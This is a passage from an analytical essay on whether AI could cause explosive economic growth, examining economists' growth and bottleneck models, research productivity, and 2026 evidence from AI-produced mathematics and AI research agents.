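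The $15,000 doesn't include a robot body, and industrial robots for jobs like spot welding cost around $100,000. Adding one for every machine worker would cut growth to about 7%, even without depreciation. The estimate is therefore more convincing for desk work than for the whole economy, although mass production could make robots much cheaper, and a machine can work all 8,760 hours of the year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee. The estimate also holds computing prices constant, but a rush to build machine workers would raise demand for chips. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that all the world's computers at the time could run at most 100 million such workers.

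Erdil and Besiroglu also consider whether more workers would make people richer. If machines don't consume, people would have to consume all the extra output, which might require better products as well as more of them. They reply that most people could consume far more without any new technology, since the richest people in every country already do. Their reply seems right for a large rise in income, but less so for one that continues for decades.

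### Faster growth through new ideas

In Erdil and Besiroglu's other main case, machines also improve technology, so doubling all physical inputs more than doubles output. Let $d$ be the returns to the inputs that investment can increase, with $d = 1$ if doubling them doubles output. Let $r$ measure how strongly research effort raises productivity. Growth keeps accelerating if

$$r + d > 1.$$

American data suggest an $r$ of about 0.32, so acceleration requires a $d$ above 0.68. This is the earlier condition with machines in place of children. Existing estimates put the combined returns to labour and capital well above 0.68, so full automation would probably meet the condition.

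The condition shows whether growth accelerates but not how quickly. With $d = 1$, $r = 0.32$ and no duplication of research, the growth rate on the model's long-run path is proportional to $Y^{0.24}$, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only 18%. Starting from 3% a year, growth would take more than 120 years to reach 30%. If cheap machine workers first lifted it to 10%, it would take under 30 years to rise from there to 30%. The cost of machines therefore matters more for growth this century than the feedback through ideas, unless automated research is far more productive than the American figures suggest.

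### The nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections and give a rough probability that each would prevent explosive growth even if AI could replace workers:

| Objection | Probability |
|---|---|
| Regulation restricts AI | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% |
| Automation spreads over many decades | 10–33% |
| AI systems are too unreliable or hard to control | 10–33% |
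| Statistics fail to record the growth | 10–33% |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% |
| People prefer goods and services made by people | 1–10% |
| Earlier technologies did not accelerate growth | 1–10% |
| Output reaches fundamental physical limits | 1–10% |

These probabilities fit Erdil and Besiroglu's roughly even odds of explosive growth only if the objections are strongly correlated. If they were independent, with probabilities of 20% for the first five and 5% for the others, the chance that none held would be only 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are correlated because very capable AI would help people overcome several obstacles at once. This is plausible for energy shortages and unreliable systems, but much less so for regulation, which might become stricter as AI became more powerful.

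### The bottleneck calculation

Several of these objections amount to saying that people would still have to do some of the work. To see how much that matters, divide all tasks into those that machines take over, with weight $w$, and those that people keep. Let $M$ and $H$ be the amounts of each that the economy produces. With an elasticity of substitution of $\sigma$ between tasks, output is

$$Y = \left[w M^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-w)H^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}.$$

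When $\sigma$ is 0.5, this simplifies to

$$Y = \frac{1}{\dfrac{w}{M} + \dfrac{1-w}{H}}.$$

When $M = H = 1$, output is also 1. If $M$ then grows without limit while $H$ stays fixed, the first term in the denominator approaches zero and output rises toward $1/(1-w)$. Unlimited production in half of all tasks therefore at most doubles output. The limit is tenfold with 90% of tasks and a hundredfold with 99%.

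The limit changes greatly with the elasticity, and with what happens to the people whose tasks machines take over:

| Weight of automated tasks | $\sigma = 0.3$ | $\sigma = 0.5$ | $\sigma = 0.7$ | $\sigma = 0.5$, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 10 | 215 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 7.2 | 100 | 46,000 | 10,000 |

In the last column, everyone who used to do automated tasks moves to the remaining ones and does them equally well. With 90% automation, this puts ten times as many people on the remaining tasks and raises the limit from 10 to 100. Some accountants could become good nurses or electricians, but probably not all, and not quickly. The true limit for $\sigma = 0.5$ is therefore somewhere between the values in the two columns.

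A limit on the level of output still allows fast growth for a while. At 30% a year, output grows tenfold in about nine years and a hundredfold in about 17 and a half. The objection is therefore stronger against long-lasting explosive growth than against a short burst.

### How hard tasks are to substitute

Erdil and Besiroglu use a survey of American estimates that puts the plausible elasticity between capital and labour at 0.45 to 0.87. They say it would have to be below about a third to prevent a massive gain, and that such a value is perhaps outside the plausible range. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3, which is also the average in another survey they cite, although they mention recent studies that give 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than that between capital and labour. Firms also respond to cheap machines by automating more tasks, which makes capital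 and labour look easier to substitute than the tasks themselves are.

If 90% of tasks are automated and workers do not move to the remaining tasks, the limit on the increase in output is less than threefold when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3 and over two hundredfold when it is 0.7. Much of the disagreement about bottlenecks therefore comes from different assumptions about this elasticity, which economists have mostly estimated for things other than tasks.

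Computers provide some direct evidence for a low value. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of business income that goes to computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share on it as it got cheaper. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, notes that a desktop machine has about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive.

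This is a form of Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, its products become cheap. If people can't easily substitute them for other things, spending shifts towards the parts where productivity rises slowly, and those parts come to determine overall growth. Suppose the output of machine tasks grows 10% a year and that of human tasks 0.5%, with each receiving half of spending at first and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. Total output initially grows by about 5% a year, but growth falls to 1.8% after 20 years and to 0.6% after 50, because machine tasks by then receive only about 1% of spending.

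### Steady growth from continuous automation

If the cost disease were the only influence on growth, growth would have faded long ago, since machines have been improving for two centuries. Aghion, Jones and Jones treat AI as the next phase of automation, after steam, electricity and transistors. In their model, improving only the tasks that are already automated runs into the cost disease, but growth can continue if machines keep taking over new tasks. Growth can stay moderate even when automation is nearly complete, and it can explode if machines take over all production and all research.

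A formula from Jones and Tonetti's model shows how fast automation has to be. When output in the automated tasks is no longer scarce, and machines take over a fraction $x$ of the remaining human tasks each year, output per worker grows by about

$$\frac{x}{1-\sigma}.$$

Jones and Tonetti estimate an $x$ of 1.7% for American business since 1950. With $\sigma$ at 0.3, the formula gives growth of 2.4% a year, enough to account for essentially all the growth in what they call labour-augmenting productivity, the kind that acts like having more workers. For growth to reach 30% a year this way, machines would have to take over about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year, twelve times the historical rate.

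The 1.7% comes from OpenAI's Deep Research tool, a language model that searches the web. Jones and Tonetti had it list essential tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had automated them at various dates. By its estimates, the automated share of business tasks rose from about a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculate that without any further automation after 1950, at least 87% of productivity growth since then would have disappeared. This historical result depends heavily on the tool's measurement of automation, which Jones and Tonetti call "heroic". When they halve the automation rate, the minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

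### Jones and Tonetti's simulations

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future, with machines helping to produce both goods and ideas. If machines improve and spread as they have in business generally, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be if growth stayed constant. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, where machines improved much faster, growth is about 6% in 2030 and almost 10% in 2040. In this second case, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

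The slow scenario is less reassuring than its first decades suggest. When the share of human tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, long-run growth in the model is

$$\frac{\Phi n}{1-\Phi},$$

where $\Phi$ measures the strength of the feedback between automation and ideas. At the estimated $\Phi$ of 0.95 and population growth of 1%, this is 19% a year, though it takes far longer than a century to get there. At 0.97 it would be 32%, and at 1 or above growth explodes. With no population growth, which the UN projects for late this century, it would be zero for any $\Phi$ below 1. The model is therefore much more informative about the next few decades than about what growth finally becomes.

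For the nearer future, Jones and Tonetti suppose that AI does half of all paid work, representing a third of the economy's income, without limit and at no cost. At $\sigma = 0.3$, output rises by less than a fifth, partly because the calculation assumes that everyone who used to do that work stays idle. If they all moved to the remaining work and did it as well as those already there, that work would still be a bottleneck, but output would rise by nearly a half.

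### Whether machines will take over the last tasks

The usual reply is that machines will remove bottlenecks by taking over the tasks that cause them. Because scarce tasks become so valuable, automating the last few raises output the most. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and workers free to move, reducing people's share of tasks from 50% to 49% raises output by 4%, while reducing it from 2% to 1% quadruples it. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that steady automation would bring slow growth at first and extremely fast growth at the end. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, agrees on the mechanism but is more cautious, concluding that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

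The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how soon machines will do the hardest tasks, and whether some tasks will always need people. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. Many of these tasks are physical, which fits Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy are often hard for machines. Evolution refined human sight and movement over millions of years, but not our ability to play chess.

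*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) states what permanent human work requires. A task is a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the task itself expands without limit or becomes infinitely valuable at the margin. People can keep such a task when computing power is limited because automating it is too expensive, but when computing power is unlimited, they keep it only if no amount of computing can automate it. It is plausible that automating some of these tasks will stay too expensive for the next few decades. The claim that they can never be automated is much stronger, since the human body is a physical system that already does them.

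Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, gives 13% for Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and attributes the difference to automation coming earlier than they consider. Jones and Tonetti's model can't settle how soon automation will come, because it takes the speed of automation from past industries. In the model, explosive growth by 2040 would require machines to spread through the economy considerably faster than they did even in computer manufacturing.

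### Nordhaus's tests and their update

William Nordhaus looked for early signs of such a change in economic statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He defines an economic singularity as a boundary beyond which growth rises rapidly because improvements in information technology cascade through the economy. The central condition for a singularity is an elasticity of substitution above one between information and everything else used in production. Otherwise, ever cheaper computing eventually stops mattering, because production also needs labour, energy and materials.

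In a version of his model that Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* describes, the elasticity is 1.25 and capital becomes 10% more productive each year while labour stays constant. Capital's share of income slowly rises and growth accelerates, although the rate of innovation never changes. Nordhaus derived six signs to look for:

- capital can easily replace labour;
- productivity growth rises;
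- capital's share of income rises;
- capital grows faster than output;
- information technology makes up a growing share of capital;
- official statistics miss a growing part of productivity growth.

American data contradicted four of the six predictions. Nordhaus separately compared prices and spending for 89 categories of consumption between 1929 and 2012. Categories whose prices fell fastest generally took a smaller share of spending, as the cost disease predicts. He concluded that the singularity was not near.

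Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* continues the exercise with twelve indicators. On 1 July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and found no decisive evidence overall. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets. The four mild ones include interest rates and electricity generation. Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity all remain neutral.

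The method compares recent values with the level that the trend had reached in 2010, so an indicator can count as positive evidence just by continuing to rise at its old pace. Both strong indicators continue earlier upward trends. A more informative indicator, one of the neutral ones, estimates how much of each dollar spent on electronics goes to capital and how much to labour throughout the supply chain. If machines could build more machines without people, capital would receive all of it. Capital's share is flat or slightly falling, so the industry that makes the machines is no closer to doing without workers.

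The Lab dropped Nordhaus's test of whether capital is growing faster than output. The full-automation formula shows that explosive growth requires output per unit of capital to rise, so capital should eventually grow more slowly than output. Nordhaus's main condition is also less decisive than it seems, because growth in Jones and Tonetti's model still explodes if machines take over every task, even though the elasticity between tasks stays at 0.3. Their slow scenarios with complete and incomplete automation are indistinguishable for about 75 years. The tests are reasonable evidence that no boom has started, but they would give little warning of one that depends on automating the last tasks.

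### Acemoglu's low estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu published what became the standard low estimate of AI's effect over ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20% of American tasks, that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within the decade, and that each such task would become about 14% cheaper. The gain in productivity is roughly the share of tasks multiplied by the saving:

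$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.14 \approx 0.6\%.$$

This is less than 0.1% a year. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) gives his estimate for total output as about 0.7–1.6% over the decade, which allows for some extra investment.

The result is low mainly because, by the first two numbers, AI affects less than 5% of tasks. Even if AI did those tasks for free, productivity would rise by only about 5%. In the same year, Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same general approach but disputed Acemoglu's choices, and their estimate was 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much. AI use has also spread quickly. Generative AI played a part in 5.7% of American working hours by mid-2025, according to *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, an article from The Economist published in The Nightly. Acemoglu's figure for how far AI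 would spread in ten years now looks too low, although using AI for an hour is not the same as automating a task.

The evidence from productivity is weaker. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that American productivity rose about 2.7% in 2025, up from an average of 1.4% over the previous decade (Fortune, 2026). A single year's rise can have many causes, and his lab's tracker still showed no break in the trend of labour productivity the following July.

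Acemoglu's estimate concerns tools that make some existing tasks cheaper over ten years. It is a useful benchmark for AI that remains an office tool, but it doesn't test premise 3 because it doesn't include machine workers that multiply as output grows.

### Energy, land and construction

Machine workers need power, metals and buildings. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that people use about a thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth from the sun, and that built-up areas cover about 1.5% of habitable land. If the economy used energy and land no more efficiently than it does now, land would run out first, after the economy had grown a little under seventyfold. At 30% growth a year, that would take about 16 years, so these limits would allow a short period of explosive growth but not a century of it.

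The time needed to build things is a more immediate problem. With energy use per unit of output unchanged, growth of 30% would require the energy supply to double every 2.6 years. Erdil and Besiroglu model such delays by letting actual investment catch up only gradually with what the economy sets aside for it. If growth would be $g_0$ without delays and the typical delay is $1/\eta$ years, it falls to

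$$g = \frac{-\eta + \sqrt{\eta^2 + 4\eta g_0}}{2}.$$

They describe the loss as minor. It is fairly small for a one-year delay, which cuts growth from 30% to 24%, but a two-year delay cuts it to 21% and a five-year delay to 16%. Power stations, mines and chip factories often take years to plan and build. AI might speed up both steps, but growth far above China's would still require heavy industry to expand much faster than it ever has.

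### Regulation and the demand for human work

Governments could limit the number of machine workers by restricting the training of AI systems, or reserve certain work for people. Erdil and Besiroglu think rules on training would become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper. They expect control of AI to resemble control of nuclear weapons rather than the stricter regulation of nuclear power. Control of nuclear weapons has been imperfect because countries have strong reasons to want them.

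They also cite a precedent from the Industrial Revolution. Britain banned the emigration of skilled workers and the export of machinery, but people smuggled out machines and blueprints from the 1780s onwards, and Parliament had given up by the 1840s. This is good evidence that one country can't keep a valuable technology to itself, but much weaker evidence about rules within a country. A law that requires a doctor to approve each treatment, or a judge to decide each case, is easier to enforce than a ban on exporting drawings. Such a law also creates the kind of human task that limits output in the bottleneck calculation.

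Customers may insist on people too. Computers play better chess than any human, but audiences still watch human champions, and many patients would prefer a human therapist. Erdil and Besiroglu guess that customers would want a person for 5–10% of present tasks. With an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7, output could still rise a thousandfold or more. If the share were 25% and the elasticity one third, output could rise at most eightfold. Erdil and Besiroglu give no direct evidence for the 5–10% figure, and the share could grow, because spending tends to shift towards services as people get richer.

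Even then, the limit would apply to gross world product, which values everything at the prices people pay. The supply of factories, chips and energy could expand enormously while gross world product grew far more slowly, because most spending would have moved to the work of nurses, teachers and performers. Such an economy might never meet Davidson's definition of explosive growth, even if its physical output grew at an explosive rate.

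## Machine research and the pace of science

Machine workers could greatly expand output without any new ideas. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, feedback through better technology alone would take more than a century to raise growth from 3% to 30%. That estimate relies on past American research, though, and machines may be much better researchers than people. Premise 3 therefore needs a separate test for science and invention.

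### The idea production function

Charles Jones's equation from the discussion of population is an idea production function, meaning that it relates new ideas to research effort and to what people already know. Written for the growth rate of technology, it is

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = k\,S^{\lambda}A^{-\beta},$$

where $A$ is technology, $S$ research effort and $k$ a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ replaces $\psi$ and is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, while $\beta$, which equals $1-\phi$, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort grows at a steady rate $g_S$, technology eventually grows at $\lambda g_S/\beta$. The ratio $\lambda/\beta$ is the return to research, meaning the growth in technology that each 1% of growth in effort brings.

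With human researchers, effort depends mostly on population and budgets. With machine researchers, it also depends on technology, because better technology makes them cheaper, more numerous or cleverer. Suppose that a 1% improvement in technology adds $m$% to research effort. Research then speeds itself up if

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,m > 1.$$

If the product is below one, each improvement leads to a smaller one, and the acceleration fades. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it might not, because ideas may get harder to find faster than the machines improve. The photocopier is an example of a machine that aided its own improvement without improving explosively. The Xerox 914 of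 1959 saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox who were designing the next copier.

### Falling research productivity

The main historical obstacle is that research has become less productive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research effort was rising and research productivity was falling across industries, products and firms. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip about every two years. Sustaining that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that chip research productivity has fallen by about 6.8% a year.

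Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the choice of baseline. After 25 doublings, chips are over 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling therefore adds over 30 million times as much density as the first, and it would be odd to expect the same number of people to manage that. The objection is fair, and it fits the evidence that productivity in the wider economy grows by roughly constant amounts. But anyone who predicts faster percentage growth still has to explain where the extra effort will come from.

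How serious the obstacle is depends on the field. The return to research can be worked out from the growth of technology and the growth of effort:

| Field | Return to research, $\lambda/\beta$ | Effort that must follow from a 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Whole American economy, 1930–2015 | about 0.3 | about 3% |
| Computer chips | about 5 | about 0.2% |
| AI algorithms | about 1 | about 1% |

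The first row uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate of 3.1 for $\beta$ and assumes no duplication. The second compares a doubling every two years with a 6.8% yearly rise in effort, and the third is Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure. Moore's law is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, but the effect there is mild, since each doubling takes only about 14% more researchers than the last. For the whole economy, the same calculation gives more than eight times as much effort for each doubling of productivity.

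Self-accelerating research is therefore much more plausible in computing than in technology as a whole. Explosive progress in one field would not automatically spread to the others.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) makes the best-known case that science could speed up sharply. It argues that machine research effort could grow so fast that falling research productivity would hardly matter.

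MacAskill and Moorhouse start from the growth of AI up to early 2025. The computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result by a factor of about three a year. Together, these made training more than ten times as effective each year. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that such gains could instead go into running existing models more cheaply. Price data support this assumption, as the cost of running a model of a given quality fell about 500-fold in under three years. The computing power available for running models was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying ten by 2.5 gives a population of machine researchers that grows 25-fold a year.

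The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe machine research effort, which grows by 2,400% a year, as growing 600 times faster. The ratio of doubling times is smaller, at roughly 80, because machine effort doubles in about two and a half months and human effort in about 18 years. This difference is still very large, but it matters only once machines contribute about as much to research as people do, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think likely within two decades.

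To get from effort to progress, they put $\lambda$ at 0.75 and $\beta$ at 2.4 in the idea production function. Effort that grows 4% a year then gives productivity growth of 1.25% a year. At that rate productivity rises about 3.5-fold in a century, so a century in a decade means a 3.5-fold rise in ten years. Solving the equation for effort that grows steadily over the decade gives:

| Rise in research effort over ten years | Years of ordinary progress achieved |
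|---|---|
| 1.5-fold, as now | 10 |
| 10-fold | 20 |
| 100-fold | 43 |
| 1,000-fold | 81 |
| 10 million-fold | about 280 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a full century of progress requires research effort to rise 600-fold or more. The 600-fold figure applies if effort jumps more than twentyfold at the start, and a steady climb needs a larger total rise. In their conservative scenario, shown in the last row, effort grows fivefold each year once machines match people. Their own simulation of that scenario gives slightly more than 300 years of progress.

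Extra research effort has steeply diminishing returns in this model. Ten times as much research by the end of the decade only doubles the progress made during it. But the conservative scenario exceeds what a century of progress requires by a factor of thousands, so the argument can hold despite large errors in the growth figures. It does depend on the assumption that thinking can substitute for everything else that research uses.

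AI researchers are divided on a similar argument, in which AI does nearly all research and technical progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the typical respondent gave a 41–60% chance that the argument was broadly correct, and this has barely changed since 2016.

### Experiments, trials and equipment

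Research also takes laboratories, materials and time. In a drug trial, researchers have to wait to see what happens to the patients. If waiting and physical work make up a share $w$ of the time a project takes, unlimited thinking can speed it up by at most a factor of $1/w$. A tenfold speed-up requires $w$ to be a tenth or less, which may be realistic for software but seems very unlikely for current drug development.

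MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that their simple model overstates the speed-up. In a footnote, they try an alternative in which extra researchers soon run out of things to do in parallel. The growth rate of technology then rises only with the logarithm of effort:

$$\frac{\dot A}{A} = \theta \ln S.$$

A ten-million-fold rise in effort lifts growth from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, still a more than tenfold increase, but growth reaches that rate only at the end of the decade. If effort rises steadily, growth averages about 10.6% a year over the ten years, enough for 70 years of ordinary progress. The true figure would be lower because the model also leaves out the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. They accept that the case is no longer clear on these assumptions.

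MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that machines could reuse old data, simulate what people now test, and design each experiment extremely carefully. They add that investors would have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories and, later, robots to run them. They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and computational biology could supply a century of progress even if medicine did not advance.

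The first replies are partly persuasive, since many experiments are badly designed or never happen for lack of money. The argument from averages is weaker because technologies depend on one another. A much better theory of disease, for example, saves few lives until somebody has tested the treatments. The slow fields may come to determine the overall pace, as bottlenecks do in the wider economy.

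AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structure of proteins, did in one year what MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate would have taken 80 years with experimental methods. Biology as a whole did not advance by 80 years, because AlphaFold removed only one slow step. Researchers still had to find out what the proteins do and whether a drug that binds to them is safe. Institutions cause delays too. During the pandemic, American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results.

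Mathematics and software depend least on experiments, trials and equipment. Software still needs some experiments, and AI developers use far more computing power on them than on the final training of their products. But these experiments often take hours or days, and a company can pay to run more of them. A speed-up should appear first in mathematics and software, and most of the evidence from 2026 concerns these two fields.

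### Mathematics in 2026

In the summer, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. It said each advance solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each, but that it didn't say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success.

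A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 families of related results and that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. That is about one family for every eleven problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI says that the average result took computing power equal to about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the claimed results include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis.

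About 42% of the main results came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026). OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. The company revised fourteen more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

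Relevance matters as well as correctness. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his own area, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Michael Douglas of Harvard, by contrast, said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics.

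A Lean proof also leaves a gap, because the computer checks the code but not the accompanying paper. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean code does not match the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. On 26 October, the company announced three more results. It published the model's output for two of them but is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, while a committee of five physicists examines it.

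All these figures come from a company that chose which results to publish. Even so, hundreds of plausible research results at three hours of computing each are strong evidence that machines can now do a large part of what pure mathematicians do. They are weaker evidence of how much the machines have added, because people may have been close to some of the same results. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), for example, describes three computer scientists who rushed out their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

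Independent testing is slower but more informative. First Proof is a project in which mathematicians supply research problems and experts grade the answers. The mathematician Daniel Litt says in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* that the models together solved "maybe eight" problems in the first round but also wrote thousands of pages of garbage. Scientific American reports that for a later round, paid graders met at Harvard for two days to do work that normally takes half a year or more per proof.

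Checking and understanding proofs is becoming the slow step in mathematics. The proof assistant Lean can do some of this work, but someone still has to decide which theorems matter and what to do with them. The delay will probably be worse in other fields, which need more experiments and where no program can certify that a result is true.

### Research on AI itself

Faster research on AI would speed up the supply of machine researchers, so the feedback argument depends on it most. AI developers report large gains, but mostly on measures they designed themselves. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them:

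| Measure | Result | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff's own estimate of their speed-up | about 4-fold | Anthropic |
| Code that Anthropic engineers merged per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8-fold rise | Anthropic |
| Research decisions on which its model beat people, April 2026 | 64%, up from 50% | Anthropic |
| Share of research computing that runs coding agents, over six months | 100-fold rise | OpenAI |
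| Technical workers' own estimate of their gain | 1.4- to 2-fold | METR |

The survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, also relies on self-reports, which are unreliable. An earlier METR experiment found that AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers slower. Lines of code and computing power measure activity rather than discoveries. The figures support the claim that AI now does much of the labour in these companies, but not the claim that research has become four or eight times faster.

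In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, extra computing power for experiments and access to the web, but could not look up the answers because the papers were not public. The original authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

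The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six.

The agents failed mainly through poor judgement. Both began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither used half of its budget. The agents' review tool never accepted a draft, and they responded to its criticism by adding caveats when they should have rethought the project. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. A second run on one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same way.

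Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders had answered the same questions themselves and knew that a machine had written the work. Stronger models have come out since. The engineering result should also make sceptics cautious, because nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Still, the faults were so basic that bias alone is unlikely to explain the rejections.

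Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much AI progress depends on such open-ended questions and how much comes from improving a score that a computer can check. Machines already beat people at some tasks with such a score, such as making a small model train faster. If most progress comes from tasks like these, the two rejections matter less.

Automating only the checkable part of research could still produce a spurt of progress that stalls. Suppose two steps each account for half the computation needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that step, the total would only halve. Cunningham and colleagues expect such spurts, and they think AI could improve quickly at narrow, checkable tasks without improving as much at other work the economy needs.

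### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how close the feedback is to the threshold. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Making training algorithms about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the index. If the return to research is one, each extra point must therefore raise research effort by about 15% for progress to sustain itself without more people or hardware.

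The actual figure seems to be lower. Anthropic's Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025, when AI seemed to speed up engineers little or not at all, and Opus 4.8. If research effort rose fourfold over that range, as Anthropic's staff reported, the gain per point is

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 9\%.$$

To reach 15%, the speed-up would have had to be almost twelvefold.

This supports their conclusion that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining, but the margin is thin. They assume that algorithms improve threefold a year, and cite other estimates that change the threshold considerably. The table keeps their assumption that research effort also grows threefold a year:

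| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Required gain per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

On the highest estimate, which covers more than the initial training, a 9% gain would be enough. But the fourfold speed-up is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and a twofold speed-up gives only about 4% per point, which is too little in every row. The threshold would also be higher if research effort were growing faster, and OpenAI's hundredfold rise in computing for coding agents suggests that it has been. The evidence therefore still supports their conclusion, though the gain per point is probably increasing as the models become more useful.

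Direct observation may not quickly show whether research has crossed the threshold. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), research can cross it before anyone sees an acceleration, and progress can be very fast below it. Improvements that companies share can also make the whole field self-amplifying when no single company is. An estimate based mainly on one developer's figures, like the 9%, could miss this effect.

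### A test for a break in science

AI benchmarks and lists of unsolved problems in operator algebra did not exist in 1750, so a comparison with the break in science and invention that began around then has to use measures that exist for both periods. The first row below counts publications that later papers cite, and the second uses the estimates of English productivity that allow for land's falling importance.

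| Measure | Before the break | After it | Similar multiple today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of cited publications | under 1% a year | 2–3% a year | from 8–9% to roughly 20% |
| Productivity growth | 2% a decade | 5% a decade | from 1.25% to about 3% a year |
| Growth of English patents | close to zero | about 4% a year | not meaningful |

Publication and patent counts will now be much less useful as measures of scientific progress. One company released 722 manuscripts in a day, and machines can cite papers as easily as they write them. Even before AI, publications grew much faster in the twentieth century without a comparable rise in income growth.

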